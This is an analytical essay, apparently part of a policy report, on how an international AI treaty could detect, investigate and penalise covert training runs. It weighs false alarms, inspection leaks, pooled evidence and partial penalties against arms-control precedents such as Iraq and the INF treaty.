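Gan's model suggests that detection could account for most of the delay, in which case halving a 10-day deadline for clarification would make little difference. In his main example, the least monitoring that would deter the follower from cheating would take an average of 31 months to reveal a secret project, although the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. The 32% chance of discovery within those 12 months is enough to deter the follower because it would lose a lot if caught. But 68% of attempts would still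 succeed. Even the most monitoring that both countries would be willing to pay for would reduce this only to about 51%.

The time available to respond also shrinks as both countries install more chips. One year into a mutual pause, a follower that started cheating would need only 8.6 months to catch up with the leader's frozen capability. Two years in, it would need 5.7 months. A one-year deadline for detecting and answering a breach would be short enough at first but too long later, so a treaty would need deadlines that shorten over time.

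However, being overtaken temporarily may not be a catastrophe. In the same model, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart and still be the first to surpass human scientists in every field. The harm from a late response depends on what the follower could do with a temporary lead.

Daley sees several limits to monitoring during training. Frequent records could reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments and how reliable a country's computing supply is, so governments may restrict what they share. He wants monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from secrets, though he admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. Some new capabilities also come from letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, which involves no new training run to monitor.

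The MIRI draft already includes some monitoring during training. American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present to approve any run above 10²² operations, and the technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run. But a government that intends to break the limit is unlikely to declare the run, and the first warning about an undeclared cluster may still come from a whistleblower after training has finished.

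## What the cheap steps cost

Monitoring data centres during training would give earlier warnings than waiting for a whistleblower, but it would also set off many more false alarms. These are acceptable only if the lower rungs of the response ladder do little harm to parties that did nothing wrong. The five-response example sets the harm to a compliant party at 1 for a clarification request, 4 for an inspection and 60 for wrongful sanctions. Those figures were invented, and there are good reasons to think the first two are too low.

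### Seven breaches among 57 alarms

Suppose the body makes 1,000 routine checks in a year, and 10 of them concern a real breach. The checks detect 70% of breaches and raise a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases. They therefore produce seven real alarms and about 50 false ones, so an alarm raises p from 1% to about 12%. In the five-response example, that probability is high enough to justify a challenge inspection.

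The body would therefore want to inspect all 57 sites. If they were all in one country, that would be nearly three times the 20 inspections a year the MIRI draft normally allows. The body might also have too few inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as usable today but describes them as labour-intensive.

The body could first use clarification requests to sort the alarms. In an earlier example, 90% of honest operators could produce logs that passed a check, and 30% of violators could forge logs that passed.

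| Cases | Real breaches | Innocent | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routine checks | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Alarms | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| Alarms where the logs fail | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Only about 10 sites would then need an inspection, and half of them would belong to violators. But two violators with good forgeries would escape, and more would escape if the question gave them time to clean their sites. About 50 innocent operators would also have to answer a formal question about cheating.

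At 12%, with the other losses unchanged, an inspection is better than a question only if its harm to a compliant party is less than about 5.2. The example put this harm at 4, with 1 for disruption and 3 for the risk of a mistaken report. That figure leaves out any harm from inspectors learning the party's secrets.

### What inspectors cannot unlearn

An inspection may reveal to a rival government how an operator's model works, and unlike a pause in training, that can't be undone. Suppose each inspection has a 2% chance of leaking something worth 100 to the host. This raises the average loss per visit from 4 to 6, so when the probability that a red line was crossed is 12%, the body should send a question instead. If it inspected all 57 sites anyway, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 68%.

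Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to monitor it. An agreement has to make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

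As an invented example, suppose that deterring a country from cheating requires a 60% chance of detection. An agreement is possible if the country can safely allow enough access for a 75% chance, but not if it can safely allow only enough for 50%, even though both sides would prefer an agreement to an arms race. If access posed no security risk, the country could open up further until the other side was satisfied. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat.

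Their historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could watch being built, but failed to limit air forces, because only inspectors could have told whether a civilian aircraft industry was secretly serving the military. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. British officials feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. An inspection can harm a host that has broken no rule, and a government whose AI programme is weaker than its allies believe might have the same worry.

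Iraq is a more serious case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, especially at presidential palaces and at the office in charge of Saddam Hussein's personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

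Coe and Vaynman conclude that if full inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them and the war would not have happened. That is hard to test. They point out that American-led investigators later searched Iraq thoroughly at modest cost, but that search came after the invasion, so it is weak evidence of what a government still in power could have allowed.

### The same trade-off in data centres

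Daley applies this argument to AI. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what traffic passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. A leak could become more damaging with time, because better analysis might extract secrets from records that looked harmless when the operator handed them over.

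Inspectors need a list of where AI chips are to notice when one is missing, but an enemy could use the same list to choose targets. Scher and colleagues would have each party register the location, type and number of chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and update the register at least every 90 days. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want other governments to know where all of those chips are.

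Collecting less information protects secrets but leaves more room to cheat. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much computation an operator could hide from an auditor who saw only power readings. On one type of Nvidia chip, the operator could hide at least 41% of the declared machine's capacity. An auditor with much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work, could reduce that share to about 6%.

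Daley thinks this trade-off can become a cycle. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

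### Tests that reveal less

Better equipment has sometimes eased the trade-off. In talks with the Soviet Union on banning intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but eventually concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 gave inspectors much narrower access. The American negotiators had found a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, they knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the chance of detection was still high enough.

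The closest AI equivalent is the yes-or-no test that Baker and colleagues recommend for ordinary checks. It is less suitable for investigating an alarm, because a "no" doesn't show what went wrong, and an honest operator would have to reveal more to show it did nothing wrong. Many small answers can also reveal a secret when combined. Daley wants the technical body to test how much information leaks when somebody repeats a query or combines the answers with other data. He cites recent research that reduced leaks, but only in six narrow verification tasks.

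The tests also have to run on a computer that neither side can secretly alter. Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters" that both sides help to guard, but building one is still an open problem. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data centre that both sides have verified, and think that a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres enforceable in this way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead describes equipment that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without relying on processors that both sides trust. The recordings are raw evidence of how the site used its chips, and somebody still has to analyse them without exposing the operator's secrets.

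Neutral inspectors could help if they reported only whether the host had complied. But both governments would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that no intelligence service had recruited them. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but the CIA still infiltrated their teams. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding inspectors at a training site from taking away data or storage devices, and logging who looks at the training data. Those rules would make it difficult to steal a model's weights, but an inspector could still memorise a useful idea.

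Deleting records early also protects secrets, but it conflicts with the ladder. Baker and colleagues suggest storing data for perhaps a few days when checks find no discrepancy. If a whistleblower came forward three months later, the records needed to clear or convict the operator would be gone. Keeping encrypted records in the operator's own country, another of their options, may be a better compromise. Inspectors would then need access only if a suspicion arose.

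### When a question sounds like an accusation

A clarification request can damage a party's reputation even if the answer is satisfactory. If a newspaper learns that a treaty body has asked a company whether it trained a banned model, customers and investors may leave before the company's five days to reply are up. The reply may also get much less attention than the question.

These harms could weaken an agreement even if nobody were ever wrongly sanctioned. Coe and Vaynman's main model has no false alarms, but they note that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a party that complied might still be punished. Bad publicity is a milder punishment than sanctions, but it would happen far more often. The checks in the example would create about 50 chances a year for an innocent party to receive it.

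Investigations may also escalate without new evidence. Officials who publicly called for an inspection have a reason to want it to find something, and if it finds nothing, they can claim that the suspect hid the evidence well. Suppose the body inspects all 57 sites and correctly clears 47 innocent parties, but still orders pauses for one in five of them, or about nine. If it then sanctioned one in five of those nine, it would make about two false findings, even though no evidence had pointed towards guilt since the original alarm.

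American intelligence agencies reasoned this way about Iraq. By 2002, they had concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise the agencies because Iraq was good at concealment. The presumption had some basis, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But once officials expect a guilty party to leave no trace, finding nothing barely lowers p, and an innocent party has almost no way to clear itself.

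It is much less certain that investigating commits governments to the next step. Psychologists have studied how people put more money into a failing project because they chose it themselves, but a council of rival governments is a very different decision-maker. In arms control, 45 countries questioned Russia about Navalny's poisoning, but none requested an inspection. The IAEA's Board waited 454 days after its second breach finding to report Iran to the Security Council. These cases suggest that moving to the next step is far from automatic, at least when many governments must agree to it. A powerful government acting alone, as the United States largely did over Iraq, may be more likely to continue from one step to the next.

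### Confidential steps and ways back down

The simplest way to protect a suspected party is to keep the first question confidential. Scher and colleagues already propose confidential channels for people who report violations, and drafters could give the accused similar protection. But secrecy prevents other parties from seeing whether the body is pursuing its cases or letting a powerful member stall. The body could partly address this by publishing how many requests it had sent and how many remained unanswered, without naming anyone until a deadline had passed.

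A visit is harder to hide than a letter, but the body can make it seem less like an accusation by also inspecting sites at random. Routine visits have been common in arms control. Scher and colleagues note that the first few years of START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons, included hundreds of on-site inspections.

Suppose the body makes 20 visits in a country each year, five because of alarms and 15 at random, and doesn't reveal which are which. An outsider who sees the inspectors arrive should put the probability of a breach at about 4%, rather than the 12% that an alarm would imply. A violator would also find it harder to tell that somebody suspected it. But the 15 extra visits expose more secrets. If each has a 2% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 26%, so the body should probably choose less sensitive sites for most of its random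 visits.

To counter momentum, the agreement can state in advance which results end a case. If inspectors visit after an alarm and report finding nothing, p falls from 12% to about 4%, which is below the threshold for even a clarification request. The body should then close the case and, if the suspicion was public, announce the closure. It would close 49 of the 57 cases after the first inspection. Two of those would be real breaches, because a rule that closes cases against innocent parties will also close some against guilty ones.

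An expiry date could also protect innocent parties from years of suspicion in cases that never reach a clear result. A suspicion might lapse after six months unless somebody produced new evidence. A suspected party could abuse this limit by refusing every request and waiting. The IAEA questioned Iran about its old sites for six years, and a six-month limit would have rewarded Iran for giving poor answers. The six months should therefore count only while the suspected party provides the access it owes.

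## Partial penalties and deterrence

Confidential questions and firm rules for closing cases make the milder responses easier on parties that did nothing wrong, but also on violators. A government that expects nothing worse than questions and inspections may decide to risk a breach, especially if it can keep the evidence too weak for sanctions.

In January 1961, when most debate about arms control concerned how to detect violations, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs. He argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*). His earlier RAND study of the same problem, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), examines what a violator has to fear besides detection.

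Iklé thought that only undoing the effects of a violation would be a weak deterrent. He summed up the cheater's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because if the injured country just restores the earlier military balance, the cheater either gets away with the violation or ends up where it started.

### Five breaches that never reach sanctions

Suppose a government is considering five small breaches, each worth 10 to it. Each has a 40% chance of reaching the middle of the ladder, where the body sends inspectors or orders a pause, and no chance of reaching sanctions. If the middle rungs carry no penalty, the government gains 50. If each breach that reaches them is penalized, the average loss per breach is 40% of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 25 to make the breaches unprofitable.

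An ordinary inspection falls well short of that. If the violator loses 4 from each inspection, the same as a compliant party in the five-response example, it still gains 42. A pause that cancels the whole benefit of a breach does better but leaves a gain of 30, because 60% of the breaches never lead to a pause. Such a pause can't leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, which is Iklé's point about restoring the balance. If each breach also required 15 of preparation that a pause made worthless, the violator would only break even.

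Inspections can also make breaches less valuable. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) counts this effect alongside the chance of detection. A violator that expects inspectors at short notice might have to use a smaller, slower cluster that it can hide quickly. If using the smaller cluster reduced the value of each breach from 10 to 6, a penalty of just over 15 would be enough to deter it.

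So far, the example has left out false alarms. Suppose a compliant party reaches the middle of the ladder about 13% of the time, a third as often as a violator. Cheating then raises the risk of being penalized only from 13% to 40%, so the penalty has to exceed 37.5 rather than 25 to deter it. At that level, a party that complied on all five occasions would expect to lose 25. If compliant parties reached the middle rungs as often as violators did, no penalty would deter cheating, however large it was.

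### Adding up the weak evidence

Baker and colleagues suggested partial penalties to stop a party from splitting one serious violation into many ambiguous ones. The body could instead combine the evidence from all the incidents and ask whether the party has been cheating repeatedly.

In the example, an alarm is three times as likely after a breach as without one, so each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3. One alarm raises the probability of a breach from 5% to only 14%. Five independent alarms multiply the odds by 243 (3⁵) and raise the probability from 5% to 93%. The body might then have enough evidence to find a breach, even though no single incident would have justified that finding.

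But the body also has to count the checks that found nothing. A check finds nothing 60% of the time if the party cheated and about 87% of the time if it didn't, so each such check multiplies the odds of cheating by about 0.69. The table shows p after five alarms for different numbers of checks.

| Checks | Alarms | Clean checks | p, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 93% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 67% |
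| 15 | 5 | 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 5% |

Together, five alarms and 15 clean checks leave p where it began. An accuser who reported only the alarms could make a party look almost certainly guilty.

The alarms also have to be independent, as repeated inspections do. Five alarms from the same badly calibrated power meter would provide little more evidence than one, so p would stay near 14%.

Pooling is slow even with honest counting. A violator that makes five breaches will set off two alarms on average, and that result, with three clean checks, raises p only to 14%. All five breaches would set off alarms only 1% of the time. If the violator continued, p would typically reach 93% after about 25 breaches and 10 alarms, and the violator would have gained 250 by then. It could also cheat in only one period out of five, which would raise its alarm rate only from 13% to 19%. Unless the individual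 checks are more reliable than these, pooling is better at stopping a long campaign than at deterring a few small breaches.

An expiry date should end the restrictions on a party and its status as a suspect, but the body should keep the evidence, including any in the party's favour, so that it can be pooled with later evidence. Otherwise, a patient violator could space out its breaches so that each suspicion lapsed before the next one began.

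### Punishing more when the evidence is stronger

Lando (2004) makes a more general economic case for partial penalties in *The Size of the Sanction*, arguing that criminal sentences should rise with the weight of the evidence. His model assumes that people commit a crime when its benefit exceeds the punishment they expect, and that more severe sentences cost society more.

Suppose a court gives the same sentence to everyone it convicts. Lando divides the convictions into a group with weaker evidence and a group with stronger evidence, so that a guilty person is equally likely to end up in either. The court then shortens each sentence in the weaker group slightly and lengthens each sentence in the stronger group by the same amount. A guilty person's expected punishment stays the same, so deterrence doesn't change. But the weaker group contains more innocent people and is therefore larger,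 so total punishment falls.

In Lando's numerical example, an offender may face either of two kinds of trial, each with a 20% chance. The evidence shows guilt with 90% certainty in one and 99% in the other. If both lead to three years in prison, an offender's expected sentence is 1.13 years. If the weaker evidence leads to one year and the stronger to five, the expected sentence rises to 1.17 years, while the total cost of imprisonment stays the same. Innocent people also serve less than half as much time, because most wrongful convictions occur in the trials with weaker evidence.

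One of Lando's assumptions does not fit AI agreements well. He assumes that a person who decides not to commit a murder can't be wrongly convicted of it, because there would be no victim and no trial. He recognises that this fails for offences such as speeding, where people may be accused when no offence took place. A suspected training run is more like speeding, because the anomaly in the power records can appear even if nobody broke a rule. Wrongful penalties therefore reduce the advantage of complying, as they did in the five-breach example.

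Moving punishment from weaker cases to stronger ones would still help in that situation, since a compliant party would expect less punishment. But this doesn't mean the body should start punishing cases it currently leaves unpunished. Lando himself thinks courts should probably impose nothing below some minimum level of evidence, if only because a trial costs too much to be worth holding for a tiny sentence.

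Siegel and Strulovici (2019), in *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, reach a similar result without increasing any sentence. They start with the best system that has only convictions and acquittals, then add a milder verdict for convictions based on the weakest evidence. The original sentence balanced the need to punish the guilty against the harm of punishing the innocent. Innocent people make up a larger share of this group than of all those convicted, so the best sentence for the group is shorter. Everyone else gets the same outcome as before. The result holds for any starting probability of guilt and any attitude to risk, whereas Lando assumes that offenders are risk-neutral.

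A treaty could impose milder sanctions for findings that only just meet its threshold. For example, it might suspend a government's vote at 90% confidence and cut off its chip imports at 99%. This is easier to defend than a partial penalty at 60%, because it reduces the penalty for parties that the treaty body would have sanctioned anyway.

Adding a middle verdict also changes how much investigation is worthwhile. Siegel and Strulovici find that further evidence becomes more valuable near the boundaries between verdicts but can become less valuable just above the original threshold for conviction. A treaty body might settle for a moderate penalty when another inspection could have cleared the party.

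### When the accused can admit the breach

The case for scaled penalties weakens if violators can confess. In *Judicial Mechanism Design*, Siegel and Strulovici (2021) consider a defendant who knows whether he is guilty and can confess in return for a fixed sentence. In the best system they find, a defendant who claims innocence goes to trial and gets either no punishment or the maximum, depending on whether the evidence passes a threshold. A defendant who confesses gets the fixed sentence, which falls between the two.

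Suppose a treaty body's inquiry leads to a sanction of 60 for 70% of violators and 5% of compliant parties. A violator that denies the breach expects to lose 42, so it would accept a penalty of 40 for admitting it. A compliant party expects to lose only 3, so it would choose the inquiry. If the body also imposed a penalty of 10 on every party the inquiry did not convict, a violator's expected loss from denying would rise by 3, but a compliant party's would rise by 9.5. Raising the sanction from 60 to about 64 instead would also add 3 to the violator's expected loss, but only 0.2 to the compliant party's.

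*Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt* (2016), an earlier paper by the same two economists, concludes that a two-verdict system with a well-chosen plea bargain is better than any system with more verdicts. But *Judicial Mechanism Design* notes in a footnote that without plea bargains, the best system imposes some punishment after an acquittal. The case for partial penalties would therefore be stronger in an agreement with no procedure for admissions than in one where violators could confess on acceptable terms.

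Governments probably couldn't run the confession system as the model describes. If every violator confessed, the body would know that everyone still denying a breach was innocent, yet it would have to sanction 5% of them to keep the threat credible. Siegel and Strulovici assume that the court can commit to this, but a council of governments probably couldn't. The offer would also fail in the five-breach example, because a violator who faces no chance of sanctions has no reason to accept a lesser penalty to avoid them.

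### Penalising a party for being suspected

Many lawyers would reject a penalty at 60% confidence, regardless of the models' results, because it punishes people whose guilt nobody has proved. The legal scholar Talia Fisher, whom Siegel and Strulovici quote, favours basing sentences on probability. But she accepts that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt is one of the main limits on state power, and calls this "a strong case against" such sentences. Lando also considers the objection that people who committed the same offence would get different punishments. He replies that this already happens when a court convicts one guilty person and acquits another.

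In the earlier example of 100 alerts, a partial penalty for every "strong" alert would punish six innocent parties as well as nine violators. A rival could also exploit such a rule by making plausible allegations, which would harm a compliant country even if none led to a finding.

Partial penalties are easier to justify when the party's conduct is certain and only its consequences are in doubt. Lando describes a model by the economist Steven Shavell in which a factory's pollution causes 40 of 100 lung cancer deaths in a neighbourhood, but nobody can tell which 40. Shavell would have the factory pay 40% of the compensation for each death. The factory definitely polluted, so the rule doesn't punish it on suspicion alone. A treaty body could similarly penalise an operator that certainly failed to keep records, without claiming that the missing records concealed a banned run.

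### Restrictions and withheld benefits

A protective restriction can harm a party as much as a penalty, but its purpose is to contain the danger until somebody has checked the facts. It should be no larger than that requires, whereas a penalty should be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. A body that extended a pause by three months to discourage others from cheating would be imposing a penalty without having found a breach. One practical way to tell whether a measure is protective is to check whether it ends as soon as the party shows that it complied.

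Withholding a benefit is a third option. An agreement might offer access to imported chips, foreign markets or shared computing power only to parties whose compliance the body can currently verify. Arms control treaties already use such incentives. Roberts notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits sales of certain chemicals to countries that stay outside it. Daley proposes that the parties to an AI agreement settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Each government would then at least know which benefits it could lose.

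To a violator, losing a benefit worth 37.5 is no better than paying a penalty of 37.5. But the body can withhold a benefit and later return it to parties that clear themselves, which greatly reduces the harm to innocent parties. Suppose, as in the earlier example of operators' logs, that 90% of compliant parties but only 30% of violators can clear themselves after an alarm. With the alarm rates from the five-breach example, a violator would permanently lose the benefit 28% of the time and a compliant party about 1% of the time. The difference is still about 27 percentage points, so a benefit of just over 37.5 would deter the violator as well as the flat penalty did. A compliant party's expected loss over the five periods would fall from 25 to 2.5.

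This calculation leaves out the harm from delay, which could be serious if the benefit were chips that a country needed that year. It also applies only if the party values the benefit and other governments can withhold it. The United States and China could each do without some of what the other would offer, but a smaller country may have little choice.

### Proof without enforcement

The calculations so far have assumed that governments impose a penalty whenever the ladder requires one. Suppose a government gains 20 from a large breach, inspectors prove 70% of such breaches, and a sanctioned government loses 60. Its expected loss is 42, which is enough to deter it. If the other governments impose the sanctions after only one finding in five, the expected loss falls to 8.4. Proving every breach would raise it only to 12, which is still less than the gain of 20.

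Iklé expected enforcement to be unreliable. He thought the injured country might not want to endanger policies it cared about more, and that world opinion would soon move on. He argued that governments had to show in advance that they would accept a "double sacrifice", paying more for their own defence and risking a renewed arms race.

If one country secretly trained a banned AI model, the obvious response would be for the others to resume their own training. That could be hard for governments to accept if they signed the agreement because they feared such models, since they would be increasing the danger they had agreed to prevent. They might prefer to tolerate a limited breach, and a violator could count on that.

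Governments that are not directly threatened have even less reason to act. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's violations. He also described how weak American evidence had damaged trust, as when the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Still, he suspected that some governments disputed American evidence because arguing about it was more convenient than imposing penalties. More evidence would not change the position of a government that was using doubt as an excuse.

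Repeating a finding of a violation does not necessarily bring the violator back into compliance. According to Russia Matters, the US State Department declared every year from 2014 to 2017 that Russia was violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia had not returned to compliance when the treaty ended in 2019 with the United States' withdrawal.

Governments sometimes enforce their agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines four cases, including a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites found it in 1983, and the United States later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the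 radar. The pressure worked by withholding a treaty the Soviet Union wanted, although relations between the two countries were also improving. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea's leaders to make the decisions the United States wanted in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s.

Milder penalties might make enforcement more likely. Lando cites work by the economist James Andreoni showing that harsher fixed sentences can weaken deterrence, because jurors who fear punishing an innocent person severely become more willing to acquit. A council that could choose only between severe sanctions and nothing might likewise avoid making a finding. Giving it the option of a moderate sanction for a proven breach could reduce that reluctance. But governments would still have to accept the burden of imposing the sanction, and they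 would not be obliged to do so however certain the breach was.
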